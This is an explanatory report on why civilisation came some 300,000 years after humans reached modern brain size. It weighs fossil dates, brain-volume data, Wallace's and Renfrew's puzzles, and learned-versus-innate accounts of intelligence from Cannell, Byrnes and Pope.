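# The delay between modern human brain size and civilisation, and what it says about learning and innate structure

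## The delay and the terms used to discuss it

*Homo sapiens* had brains of modern size roughly 300,000 years ago. People began to farm less than 12,000 years ago, and the oldest writing is a little over 5,000 years old. Archaeologists have argued for decades over the reasons for this delay. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the question, because humans are the only known case of a general intelligence appearing and then transforming its surroundings. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) wrote that the species spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before it started civilisation, "even after achieving modern brain size". Ruthenis writes about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, and he took the human case as a sign that a mind can have general intelligence for some time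 before the results become visible.

Other people draw different conclusions from the same observation. Some hold that intelligence is mostly learned, and that people spent the time accumulating things worth learning. Others think that natural selection kept changing the brain after its size levelled off. Still others think that population size and climate determined when farming could begin, regardless of what was happening in people's minds.

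In this report, the delay is the time between the first *Homo sapiens* with brains of modern size and the first farming, cities and writing. Farming began about 6,000 years before the first cities and writing, so the length of the delay depends on which end point a writer uses. "Civilisation" means farming settlements followed by cities and writing. The term refers to a set of institutions and is not a ranking of peoples.

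### The dates

The starting date depends on a handful of fossils. At Jebel Irhoud, once a cave in Morocco, excavators found human bones in the same layer as flint tools that had been heated by fire. Heating releases the energy that natural radiation has stored in a flint's crystals. The energy then builds up again at a rate that depends on the surrounding sediment. When a laboratory reheats the flint, it releases this energy as light, which researchers use with the build-up rate to calculate the time since the fire. Richter, Grün and colleagues (2017), in *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, dated six flints from the fossil layer this way. The ages ranged from 295,000 to 378,000 years, with a weighted average of 315,000 and a standard error of 34,000. They also recalculated the age of a human tooth from the site by a separate method and got 286,000 years, which is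 consistent with the flint dates.

The date for the Omo I skeleton, from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia, is a minimum, because it comes from volcanic ash that fell after Omo I died. The ash forms a bed more than two metres thick above the spot where the skeleton was found. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, matched the chemistry of the ash to an eruption of the Shala volcano, some 350 kilometres away, and dated crystals from that eruption to 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000. Nobody yet has a firm maximum for the skeleton's age. Many accounts still give the previous estimate of about 197,000 years.

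| Event | Approximate date (years ago) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Jebel Irhoud fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 247,000 to 383,000 (95 percent range) |
| Omo I, Ethiopia | at least 233,000 | 22,000 either way on the minimum; no firm maximum |
| Early ornaments and engravings, such as pierced shells and scored ochre | 140,000 to 75,000 | Archaeologists disagree about which objects count, and older ones may have perished |
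| First farming, south-west Asia | 11,500 | About 1,000 either way, depending on whether one counts tended wild plants or domesticated ones |
| First cities, Mesopotamia | 5,500 | Several centuries, depending on what counts as a city |
| First writing, Mesopotamia | 5,300 | A century or two |

On these figures, about 96 percent of the species' existence came before farming ((315,000 − 11,500) / 315,000). Dating errors barely change this share, which is 95 percent with the youngest age in the 95 percent range for Jebel Irhoud and 97 percent with the oldest. The share before writing is 98 percent. These are shares of years. The share of all human lives is much smaller, because far fewer people were alive at any one time before farming than after it.

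A more serious doubt is which fossils belong at the start. Hublin and colleagues (2017), in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, found that the faces, jaws and teeth resemble those of modern people while the braincase is more primitive, and they placed the fossils at an early stage of the *Homo sapiens* lineage. Jebel Irhoud is still usually considered the site of the oldest known members of the species, as in Reuters' *Fossils Found in Morocco May Be Close Homo Sapiens Ancestor* (2026), a story about 773,000-year-old jawbones from Casablanca. But Vidal and colleagues note that the most widely accepted fossils with unmistakably modern skulls are Omo I and a later find from Herto, also in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old. A definition that requires a tall, rounded skull and a chin therefore gives the delay a later start.

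### What "modern brain size" means

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside the skull, in millilitres. The traditional method is to make a cast of the braincase and measure how much water it displaces. Most laboratories now calculate the volume from computed tomography scans of the skull. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, point out that both methods usually involve some reconstruction, because few fossil skulls are complete. They add that the two methods can give different results, such as 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by scan for one skull from Java. They think the condition of the specimen generally matters more than the choice of method.

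Tattersall and colleagues list a mean of 1,330 ml for living people, based on more than 500 skulls, with a range of 1,250 to 1,730 ml. The lower limit is almost certainly too high, because it is only 80 ml below the mean while the upper limit is 400 ml above it, and anatomists routinely measure healthy adults at around 1,100 ml. The mean is more trustworthy, and it is enough for a comparison with the early fossils. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud measure 1,375 and 1,467 ml, both above the modern mean, and the Herto skull measures about 1,450 ml. Omo I is too fragmentary to give a reliable figure.

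*The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) reports the same result from scans of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens*. Brain size was within the present range by 300,000 years ago, although brain shape kept changing for another 200,000 years or more. Ruthenis's claim therefore holds for size. A weaker form of it holds even for someone who rejects Jebel Irhoud, because the Herto skull, which is measurable and widely accepted as modern, is nearly 150,000 years older than the first farms.

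Brains of roughly modern size are older than *Homo sapiens*, which makes size an imprecise starting point for the delay. Tattersall and colleagues give 1,165 to 1,325 ml for six European and African skulls of *Homo heidelbergensis*, a species that had appeared by about 600,000 years ago. The upper end of that range overlaps with the range for living people, even using the doubtful lower limit they give for the latter. The delay is counted from 300,000 years ago because *Homo sapiens* appeared then, but brain volume did not suddenly increase at that date.

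Average brain volume has also changed since then. Tattersall and colleagues report a mean of 1,499 ml for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the later part of the last ice age, which is larger than today's mean. They put the subsequent fall at 12.7 percent, but that is a percentage of the modern mean. As a percentage of the earlier mean, the fall is 11.3 percent. Brains were therefore, if anything, getting smaller when people were building the first cities.

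Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. In the same tables, 25 adult Neanderthals average 1,415 ml and range from 1,172 to 1,740 ml. Tattersall and colleagues conclude that Neanderthals and ice-age *Homo sapiens* had brains of effectively the same size, probably even allowing for body size. Neanderthals never farmed, but we can't conclude much from that, since they died out nearly 30,000 years before anyone farmed, and nobody knows what they would have done in the warmer climate that followed. Still, anyone who dates the start of the delay from modern brain size has to do the same for Neanderthals, or else explain what *Homo sapiens* had that Neanderthals lacked.

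### Three intervals

Writers often treat the delay as a single stretch of time. It helps to cut it at the points where the archaeological record changes.

- **From modern brain size to symbolic objects**, such as beads and engravings: somewhere between 175,000 and 240,000 years, counting from Jebel Irhoud.
- **From symbolic objects to farming**: between about 65,000 and 130,000 years.
- **From farming to writing**: about 6,000 years, or 2 percent of the whole.

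Tattersall and colleagues discuss the delay between modern brains and symbolic objects. They argue that the new anatomy was in place by about 230,000 years ago and that people began to think in symbols around 100,000 years ago, probably when they invented language. They compare this with birds, whose ancestors had feathers long before they used them to fly. The argument depends on the objects, and archaeologists dispute whether a scarcity of beads shows a scarcity of symbolic thought. They also dispute the related label "behavioural modernity", which covers the ornaments, art and complex tools that researchers once took as signs of a modern mind.

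The "sapient paradox", a phrase coined by the archaeologist Colin Renfrew, concerns a later period. Renfrew held that the biological basis of the species was certainly in place by around 60,000 years ago, and he asked why settled life and its institutions did not appear until about 10,000 years ago. His question therefore falls within the period between the appearance of symbolic objects and farming. People at the start of his period already had ornaments, and they soon had cave paintings.

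Ruthenis measures the delay from modern brain size to "starting up civilization", which combines the time before symbolic objects with the time before farming. The total is about 300,000 years, so his "thousands of years" is a large understatement. In principle this doesn't harm his argument, because he only needs some gap between having a capacity and using it. But a gap of 300,000 years calls for a different explanation from one of 3,000. People could plausibly work out a new way of living in a few thousand years, whereas 300,000 years is more than 10,000 generations, long enough for a great deal of genetic change, for several ice ages and for whole populations to vanish along with what they knew.

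An explanation for one part of the delay may not explain another. If a genetic change 80,000 years ago made people better at handling symbols, that might explain why ornaments are rare before then, but not why people with the change went almost 70,000 years without farming. The end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, may well help explain when farming began, but it can't explain why beads were scarce 250,000 years ago. Two writers who disagree about the cause of the delay may be explaining different parts of it.

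### Learning from scratch and innate structure

People care about the delay largely because they hope it can settle how much of human intelligence is learned and how much is built in. The terms used to discuss this question cause as much difficulty as the evidence.

The most careful definition on the learning side comes from *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. In his sense, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals initially help the animal survive no more often than chance would, and become helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that begins with random connection strengths fits the definition, as does a blank flash drive, which is useless until something is stored on it.

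Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the striatum (a set of deep brain structures that help select actions) and the cerebellum all learn from scratch. Together they make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. On his hypothesis, the brainstem and hypothalamus do not learn from scratch, so they must produce any useful behaviour that a newborn shows without having learned it. He is unsure how mainstream this view is among neuroscientists.

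Learning from scratch differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate because genes still supply the rules by which connections change with experience, the rules that turn current inputs into outputs, the large-scale wiring diagram, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. Byrnes says the cortex would still be learning from scratch even if 50,000 patches of it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms, although he doubts it is nearly that varied. The learning also doesn't have to come from the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird learns how by trial and error, and most people would call the resulting song innate.

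"Innate structure", then, covers several things that a writer can accept or reject separately. It helps to sort them into three levels.

The first two terms are brain size, meaning the number of neurons, and wiring plan, meaning which regions connect to which. Endocranial volume is a rough guide to size, but it does not measure wiring, which could differ between two brains of 1,400 ml.

The next level consists of learning rules, which determine how experience alters the connections, and rewards, which determine which outcomes the brain treats as good or bad. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2016 proposal that evolution has built many highly specific cost functions, or internal measures of error, each of which may train a different part of the cortex to learn what an animal needs for its way of life. An animal with such rewards would reliably learn the same skills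 as its parents without inheriting the skills themselves.

The last level is specific content, meaning knowledge or behaviour that does not have to be learned. Byrnes gives the example of a brainstem circuit in mice that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run.

Keeping these levels apart makes it clear that learning from scratch is compatible with genetic change having played a part in the delay. A mutation 80,000 years ago could have prolonged the period in which children learn quickly, or made it more rewarding for them to copy adults. The cortex would still have learned from scratch, but with better rules or a stronger incentive, and the results might have been enormous. A late change that installed content in the cortex, such as a ready-made grammar, would be hard to reconcile with the learning view.

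Two broader positions stand at opposite ends of this debate. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued for learning in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). A universal learning machine starts with a prior, which is an initial weighting over the models or programs it might use; a utility function, which determines what it values; and a general learning algorithm, which keeps improving its internal program. Cannell holds that the human brain is such a machine, that it learns all its significant mental algorithms, and that genes supply only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. On this view, a brain's eventual abilities depend heavily on its size and how much it has had the chance to learn from.

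The rival position is evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made influential. It holds that the mind is a large collection of specialised programs, or modules, each shaped by natural selection for a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate. On this view, learning still happens, but it mostly adjusts modules that already exist.

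Of the three levels, both sides accept that the wiring plan and the learning rules are innate. They disagree about how much specific content is innate, with Cannell allowing very little and Cosmides and Tooby a great deal. Byrnes is close to Cannell on the cortex but gives more weight to the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks innate behaviour has a large role. Cannell describes the disagreement as being about how much information about particular tasks comes from the genome relative to experience.

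### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second. It isn't enough that it fits. In symbols, if *E* is the observation and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the hypotheses, then

P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*) = [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)] × [P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂)].

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after the observation. The first factor on the right is the odds before the observation, and the second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the observation changes them. If someone starts at even odds and observes something with a probability of 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, the odds become three to one in favour of the first. If the probability is 0.6 under both, the odds don't change, however well either hypothesis explains the observation.

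Cannell applies a version of this test when he asks what we should expect to find if the brain is a universal learner and what we should expect if it is a set of modules. He warns that finding things that brains fail to learn in practice proves little, because a universal learner with limited time and memory would also fail at many tasks. An old computer chip may be unable to finish some calculation within a human lifetime and still be a general-purpose computer. He also concedes that the same areas of cortex do the same jobs in almost everybody, which seems to favour modules. The likelihood test somewhat weakens this evidence. Nerves from the eyes reach the same part of the cortex in every normal brain, so a general learner with an innate wiring plan would probably also use the same area for vision in almost everybody.

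The four views that people defend all lead us to expect a long delay, whether because knowledge builds up slowly, because a new capacity takes time to show, because the brain was still changing, or because people were few and the climate was harsh. The delay alone is therefore weak evidence for any one of them over another, with a likelihood ratio not far from one. A delay of 300,000 years is strong evidence against another hypothesis, which hardly anyone defends, that a brain of modern size is enough in any environment to bring about farming and cities within a few thousand years.

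The length of the delay could help distinguish between the four views if they predicted different lengths. Suppose one hypothesis treats every delay from zero to a million years as equally likely, which gives a 10 percent probability to a delay of between 250,000 and 350,000 years. A second hypothesis that treats only delays between 200,000 and 400,000 years as possible, all equally likely, gives the same window 50 percent. A delay within that window would then favour the second hypothesis by a factor of five. But this advantage counts only if the range was set in advance, and all four views were developed after archaeologists already knew that farming came very late.

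## How Wallace and Renfrew made the delay a puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was among the first to think that human brains had become large too early. He said so briefly at the end of a magazine review in April 1869. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he argued at length that natural selection alone could not have produced the human brain. More than a century later, Colin Renfrew found a different puzzle in much the same facts.

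In the vocabulary of his time, Wallace used "savages" for people who lived by foraging or in other small societies without writing, such as Aboriginal Australians and Andaman Islanders. "Civilised man" mostly meant Europeans, and a "philosopher" was anyone of great learning, including scientists. He ranked peoples as higher and lower races, and his low opinion of how foragers lived came partly from that ranking. But his argument also needed people everywhere to have much the same mental capacity, whatever use they make of it, and that idea weakens the case for the ranking.

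### Wallace's argument

Wallace's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Natural selection builds only what is useful to its owner at the time. It can't prepare an organ for some future need.
2. The size of a brain is one of the best measures of its mental power.
3. Foragers, both living and prehistoric, have brains nearly as large as a philosopher's.
4. Forager life takes little more intelligence than an ape's life.
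5. Foragers therefore have far more brain than they need, and natural selection alone did not give it to them.

Wallace took his account of selection from Darwin, who had insisted that selection makes an animal only good enough to survive against its competitors. Wallace's evidence about brain size was much weaker. He claimed that European men with less than 65 cubic inches of brain (about 1,070 ml) were always severely disabled, but plenty of healthy people have brains of about that size. He also claimed that great men such as Napoleon had large heads.

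Wallace compared peoples using two collections of skulls. The average volume was 94 cubic inches (1,540 ml) for Germanic Europeans, 91 (1,490 ml) for Inuit and 82 (1,340 ml) for Australians and Tasmanians. The lowest average, from a handful of southern African skulls, was 77 (1,260 ml). An orangutan's skull holds about 28 (460 ml). The collections were small and unrepresentative, and the averages aren't adjusted for body size, so the differences between the human groups mean very little. Wallace's argument depended only on the gap between people and apes, which is real. He also noted that the few prehistoric skulls then known were about as large as modern ones.

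Wallace then tried to show how little of their mental capacity foragers used. At Cambridge, the best mathematics students often scored thirty times as many marks as the weakest who still earned honours. Wallace thought a good mathematician had more than a thousand times the mathematical ability of someone who counted only to three or five, yet their brains might differ in size by no more than six to five. He inferred that foragers' brains could do far more with training. He also compared their hunting with that of wolves and jaguars, and their food stores with those of foxes. He wrote that abstract thought would be useless to them, or even harmful, because it would distract them from the sharp senses on which their lives depended.

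The thousand-to-one figure is a guess, and examination marks don't measure capacity on a fixed scale. But the inference from training is sound. If a child from a foraging society can learn algebra, the ability to learn it existed before anyone in that society had any use for algebra. Wallace's critics had to account for this observation.

Wallace's own explanation was that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man", much as farmers had guided the development of wheat and the dairy cow. Someone who knew only the laws of evolution might wrongly deny that anyone had guided the cow's development. Wallace made similar arguments about the hand, the singing voice and hairless skin. He accepted that his theory might be mistaken, but thought the difficulties would remain.

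### Replies to Wallace

Before he saw Wallace's 1869 article, Darwin wrote to him on 27 March that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning natural selection. After reading it, Darwin praised most of the article in a letter of 14 April, but told Wallace "I differ grievously from you" and said he saw no need for any additional cause in the human case.

Darwin gave his reasons later, in the first part of *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he denied that foragers had little use for intelligence. He argued that even the people whom Europeans thought most primitive had spread more widely than any other highly organised animal. They made weapons, traps and canoes, and they used fire to make tough roots digestible and poisonous ones safe. Darwin attributed these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, all of which selection could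 favour. In the second edition he added a remark by the American philosopher Chauncey Wright that even slight proficiency in language might take more brain power than the greatest proficiency in anything else. Since every human society has language, Wright's suggestion, if correct, would explain most of the brain capacity that Wallace thought foragers didn't use.

Wallace had once held something close to Darwin's view. In an 1864 paper he argued that, once human intelligence had passed a certain level, selection acted on the mind and had little effect on the body. Darwin reread the paper in 1870 and dared Wallace to refute his own argument.

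Darwin's reply explains why foragers would have large brains, but it doesn't directly explain why those brains can do algebra. He came closer to explaining this when he commented on hands, saying that an animal that could throw a stone accurately or chip a flint could, with practice, make almost anything that a civilised person can make. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this idea the centre of his reply to Wallace in *The Panda's Thumb* (1980). A factory might buy a computer only to run its payroll, but the same machine can do many other calculations because of how it works. Likewise, selection may have enlarged the brain for finding food or dealing with other people, and the brain could then do things it hadn't been selected for. Gould thought that Wallace applied natural selection too strictly by expecting every capacity to have been useful when it arose.

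I find little to object to in this as an answer to Wallace's logic.

Gould's account removes the need for a guiding intelligence, because an organ can have abilities beyond its first use without anyone having planned them. It is less useful for predicting which extra abilities to expect, since it would fit a brain that could learn algebra or one that could not.

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, tried to be more specific in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He began from Wallace's puzzle and argued, like Darwin, that forager life is mentally demanding. Plants defend themselves with poisons and shells, and animals with speed, armour and caution. These defences change only over many generations, but people can get round them within a lifetime by working out a trap, a weapon or a way to wash the poison out of a root. To do so they have to reason about objects, forces, substances, places and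 the intentions of others. Such knowledge is also worth sharing, which makes language and cooperation more valuable. Pinker calls this way of making a living the cognitive niche.

He then proposed how such reasoning could lead to mathematics and science. People extend concepts from physical and social problems to abstract ones, as when they speak of prices rising or of one argument being stronger than another, and they can combine these extended concepts without limit. This provides a mechanism for Gould's general point. He is less convincing when he infers from the difficulty of people's tasks that individuals were clever. Someone can follow an inherited recipe for making a root safe to eat without understanding why it works, so a society's techniques may be much more sophisticated than the reasoning of any one member.

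### Renfrew's paradox

Wallace knew that some large skulls were old, but he could not reliably date them. By the time Renfrew described the sapient paradox, first in a 1996 chapter and more fully in a 2008 paper, archaeologists had radiocarbon dates and geneticists could estimate when populations had separated.

In *Becoming Human*, a lecture to the British Academy, Renfrew (2006) divided the human past into two phases. In the "speciation" phase, genetic and cultural change together produced *Homo sapiens* in Africa, more than 100,000 years ago. People of that time made tools and controlled fire, and Renfrew inferred that they could speak and work out what others were thinking. In the "tectonic" phase, named from the Greek word for a carpenter, people began to deal with the material world in new ways, and their cultures changed a great deal while their genes changed very little.

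Renfrew based the claim about genes on the migration out of Africa, which he dated to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago. The migrants' descendants went to Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas. They all have language, which is hard to explain unless the migrants already had the capacity for it. He concluded that a child born today differs very little in innate capacity from one born 60,000 years ago.

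The history of farming supports him on one point. People began farming independently in western Asia, China and Central America, among other places. Their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years, so a single late mutation for farming could hardly have reached them all in time, and separate mutations at about the same time would be a remarkable coincidence. Smaller genetic changes could still have made some difference.

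Renfrew gave different dates for the start of the tectonic phase. In the 2006 lecture, it starts with the migration. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, Renfrew (2013) put its start 10,000 years ago and counted from the origin of the species, which he placed 200,000 years ago. That leaves about 190,000 years between the phases, and he asked of this interval, "So what took so long?" Counting from the migration instead gives about 50,000 years.

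Renfrew took for granted the early capacity for civilisation that had puzzled Wallace, and asked why its results came so late. If Darwin and Pinker are right that foragers have always needed to reason well, then foragers needed most of the ability Wallace thought surplus, but it becomes harder to explain why such capable people took so long to farm. Wallace thought that a fully developed brain would need only "a few generations of use and habit" to make rapid progress possible under favourable conditions, but Renfrew's dates allow thousands of generations.

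Renfrew also thought that other archaeologists exaggerated how much had changed when *Homo sapiens* first reached Europe. In an interview with the online magazine Edge, he imagined a visitor from space comparing hunter-gatherers of 30,000 years ago with those who lived before *Homo sapiens*. The visitor would probably not think the newer species cleverer, since it had built "no pyramids, no temples". Renfrew admired the cave paintings of France and Spain but pointed out that few other places had anything like them.

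### Renfrew's answer

Renfrew explained the delay by arguing that some of the concepts complex societies depend on did not exist until people settled down and lived among lasting possessions and buildings. He thought people formed these concepts by handling objects, rather than thinking of them first and then making objects to express them. He called this process material engagement.

Renfrew's clearest example was weight. Someone has to feel that one stone is heavier than another before they can think of weight as a quantity, and a standard set of stone weights then lets people compare goods that have little else in common. Value works similarly. Gold is not much use for tools, but at Varna in Bulgaria, about 6,500 years ago, mourners buried some of the dead with large amounts of it. Once a community agrees that gold is precious, people can store wealth, display it and demand it from others.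 Renfrew treated the sacred as another such concept, which people sustained through images, offerings and buildings set aside for ritual.

Weight is a persuasive example, because it is hard to imagine anyone inventing standard weights without goods to measure. The other two examples are more doubtful. At Sunghir in Russia, more than 30,000 years ago, foragers buried their dead with thousands of ivory beads that must have taken a long time to carve, so they surely valued some objects highly. Aboriginal Australians had sacred places without farming or permanent towns. In Renfrew's own chronology, ritual activity in western Asia came before the first settled villages, and nearly life-sized human images appeared a few centuries before farming. Settled life may have made these concepts more powerful, but it can't have created them all.

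Renfrew's answer also doesn't explain why people settled when they did. If new concepts came from settled life, they can't be the reason it began, and most of the delay he set out to explain came before people settled. His answer works better for the later period, when villages grew into cities with rulers, temples and trade.

The psychologist Merlin Donald reviewed the 2008 paper and the others in its volume for the neurology journal *Brain*. In his review, *The sapient paradox* (2009), he considered two ways the puzzle might disappear. Climate might explain the delay, since the last ice age effectively prevented farming and people took it up fairly quickly afterwards. Or there may have been no real delay, since people had invented boats, navigation, painting and sculpture long before they farmed. The tectonic phase could just as well start with the first boat or the first painted cave.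 The path to modern life would then look more gradual, with each invention adding to people's means of thinking until they reached a tipping point.

Donald took both objections seriously but thought Renfrew's central observation still held. Change became much faster about 10,000 years ago, and he knew of no evidence for a major change in the brain that would explain it. He agreed with Renfrew that the interaction between brains and material culture explains much of the acceleration, but added that people first had to improve their technology for communicating in symbols.

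However, an acceleration is less puzzling than a long wait followed by a sudden start. Suppose a society's stock of techniques doubles every 10,000 years because each technique makes others easier to invent. After 60,000 years the stock is 64 times as large, and slightly more than half of the increase has come in the last 10,000 years, even though the rate of doubling never changed. Steady compounding could produce much of what Donald found striking. It would not by itself explain why people in several separate parts of the world began to farm within a few thousand years of one another.

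## The view that intelligence is learned and the delay was time spent accumulating knowledge

Several writers on AI have built their account of human intelligence on the idea that knowledge compounds. Their argument runs as follows.

1. People had brains of modern size by about 300,000 years ago.
2. Much later, what people could do increased enormously.
3. No genetic change of comparable size happened in between.
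4. The increase therefore came from what brains learned, and the delay was the time people needed to accumulate that knowledge.

The first premise is sound for brain size. The second is true of societies but less clearly true of individuals, because foragers also need to know a great deal. The total knowledge spread across a society has grown greatly, but any one person holds only a small part of it.

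The third premise is the easiest to attack. The brain's shape kept changing for much of the delay, and some researchers think its internal organisation did too. The independent origins of farming suggest that the premise is safest for about the last 10,000 years.

### Cannell's scaled-up primate brain

Jacob Cannell starts from the claim that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Much of the evidence comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who count neurons in many species and look for rules relating the counts to brain size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that the human brain fits all the known rules for primates. Its mass is as expected for its number of neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere in the brain is also as expected, and some other primates have a higher ratio. Only the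 total number of neurons is remarkable. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of research on brain development, puts the total at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans, and suggests that our superior abilities might simply reflect this difference.

These rules concern numbers and volumes, so they can't show that the wiring is the same. Some evidence also suggests that proportions changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, is as large as expected for a primate with a brain that size. But it also cites figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 9 percent in marmosets.

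Brain size may explain only part of this increase. A chimpanzee's brain is nearly 50 times as heavy as a marmoset's, but its prefrontal share is less than double the marmoset's. Our brains are only about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, yet our prefrontal share is nearly double the chimpanzee's. These figures are uncertain because Brodmann worked more than a century ago and anatomists still disagree about where the prefrontal cortex begins.

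Cannell allows for some changes of this kind. He estimates that a human brain gets perhaps ten times as much effective training as a chimpanzee's, with a factor of three from its size and a factor of two from a longer childhood. That leaves a factor of about 1.7 for everything else, including changes in the brain's layout.

Cannell's argument also requires the cortex to be general, meaning that it can learn from whatever inputs it receives. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he supports this with an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2000), who rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there developed response patterns typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, although not as well as with normal visual cortex. Cannell thinks the crude surgery may explain the difference.

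His other main example is blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes. Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of people who do this and found that they process the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. Few of our ancestors can have needed this skill, so natural selection is unlikely to have produced a circuit for it. These findings support the idea that the cortex is flexible, but ferrets have a flexible cortex too, so flexibility alone can't explain why humans developed farming and ferrets didn't.

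Cannell also argues from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even a genome that did nothing except build brains would have only one bit for every 17,000 connections. Cannell infers that genes specify the brain's large components and that learning fills them in. This calculation rules out a genome that lists connections one by one, but the genome could still contain compact instructions for a particular ability, because a short program can produce an intricate structure.

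A commenter on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected that damage to certain regions causes specific disabilities, such as an inability to recognise faces, and that many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. Newborn animals are a problem for anyone who thinks that all behaviour is learned, but Cannell allows for a small library of innate circuits, and Byrnes would place such behaviour in the brainstem. The evidence from brain damage is weaker, because a stroke can also destroy someone's ability to read, and nobody thinks that evolution built a circuit for reading.

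### One lifetime of data, or many

On Cannell's view, brain size and flexibility changed little during the delay, so they can't explain the later growth in what people could do. He attributes that growth to culture. An animal's brain learns from one lifetime of experience, while a human brain also learns, through language, from a compressed record of other people's experience. The data available to each learner was therefore no longer fixed at about one lifetime's worth, but began to grow with *N* × *T*, where *N* is the number of people and *T* is the number of generations whose knowledge survives.

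Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁶ bits by the age of 30, and that all of human experience comes to about 10²⁷ bits. The second figure is the first multiplied by 100 billion, roughly the number of people who have ever lived.

Children today have no more waking hours than children had 100,000 years ago, so they still take in only about 10¹⁶ bits. Culture changes what those bits contain. A child can now learn in a few seconds that dirty water spreads cholera, which people discovered only after thousands had died. Cannell accepts that one could call this better data rather than more data. Nobody knows 100 billion times as much as an early *Homo sapiens* did, and the factor of 100 billion is at most a limit on what culture could draw on.

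He compares the beginning of this process to a nuclear chain reaction. Our ancestors' discoveries mostly died with them until brains were large enough, and communication good enough, for the gains from each discovery to exceed the effort of preserving it. Knowledge then began to multiply, which made large brains and long childhoods more valuable, so natural selection favoured both. On this account, culture was already important before brains reached their modern size, and the delay was the slow early part of growth that had already begun.

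Cannell has tried to generalise this into a formula in which the capability of a brain or an artificial network is proportional to its computing power multiplied by its training time. Pilot whales do not fit the formula easily. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many cortical neurons as a person, and Cannell notes that it reaches sexual maturity about 50 percent faster. Even if that means half the training time, the formula implies that pilot whales should be about as capable as people, yet they have no technology.

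Cannell explains this by saying that the open ocean offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools. This is plausible, but it means that brain size and training time are not enough. Living on land and having hands also matter, and people's hands come from their genes.

### Pope on death and culture

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the speed of learning with the speed of evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is a reply to people who expect AI systems to become much more capable very suddenly because humans did. "Sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a sudden jump in an AI system's capabilities after which the system is no longer aligned. Pope thought the human jump had a specific cause and drew conclusions about AI from it.

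In most species, he argued, each generation learns throughout its life, and everything it learned is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits only a slight change in the population's mix of genes, which comes from some animals reproducing more than others. Humans, however, pass on part of what they have learned before they die, so each generation learns from better material than the last. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which engineers train one AI model on the outputs of another.

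He then tried to estimate how much difference this makes. Suppose that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each brain then makes

2 × 630,000,000 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

which Pope gives as about 1.2 billion. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the permanent stock of culture, about 120,000 updates' worth remains from each generation. Pope rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

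The conclusion follows only if one generation of natural selection achieves as much as one brain update, defined as half a second of one person's learning. Pope thinks this comparison probably overstates what evolution achieves, since a brain is likely to learn more efficiently. But one generation of selection tests thousands of gene variants at once, in every member of a population and over whole lifetimes. A brain spends many of its half-seconds learning nothing that lasts, and many others learning what every earlier generation also had to learn, such as how to walk. Relearning these things maintains the stock of knowledge but doesn't increase it.

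The rate of two updates a second is also arbitrary. Counting every change to every connection in the brain would give a vastly larger number, and the ratio would grow with it. The share of one in 10,000 is another assumption, which Pope chose because it seemed low. A proper comparison of culture with evolution would require measuring both in the same unit, such as bits of useful information gained per generation. Pope does not attempt this, and it would be very hard.

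His general claim doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a generation of selection were worth 1,000 brain updates instead of one, culture would still be 100 times faster. Recent history also supports him. About ten generations separate the first steam railways from gene editing, and human genes have hardly changed in that time.

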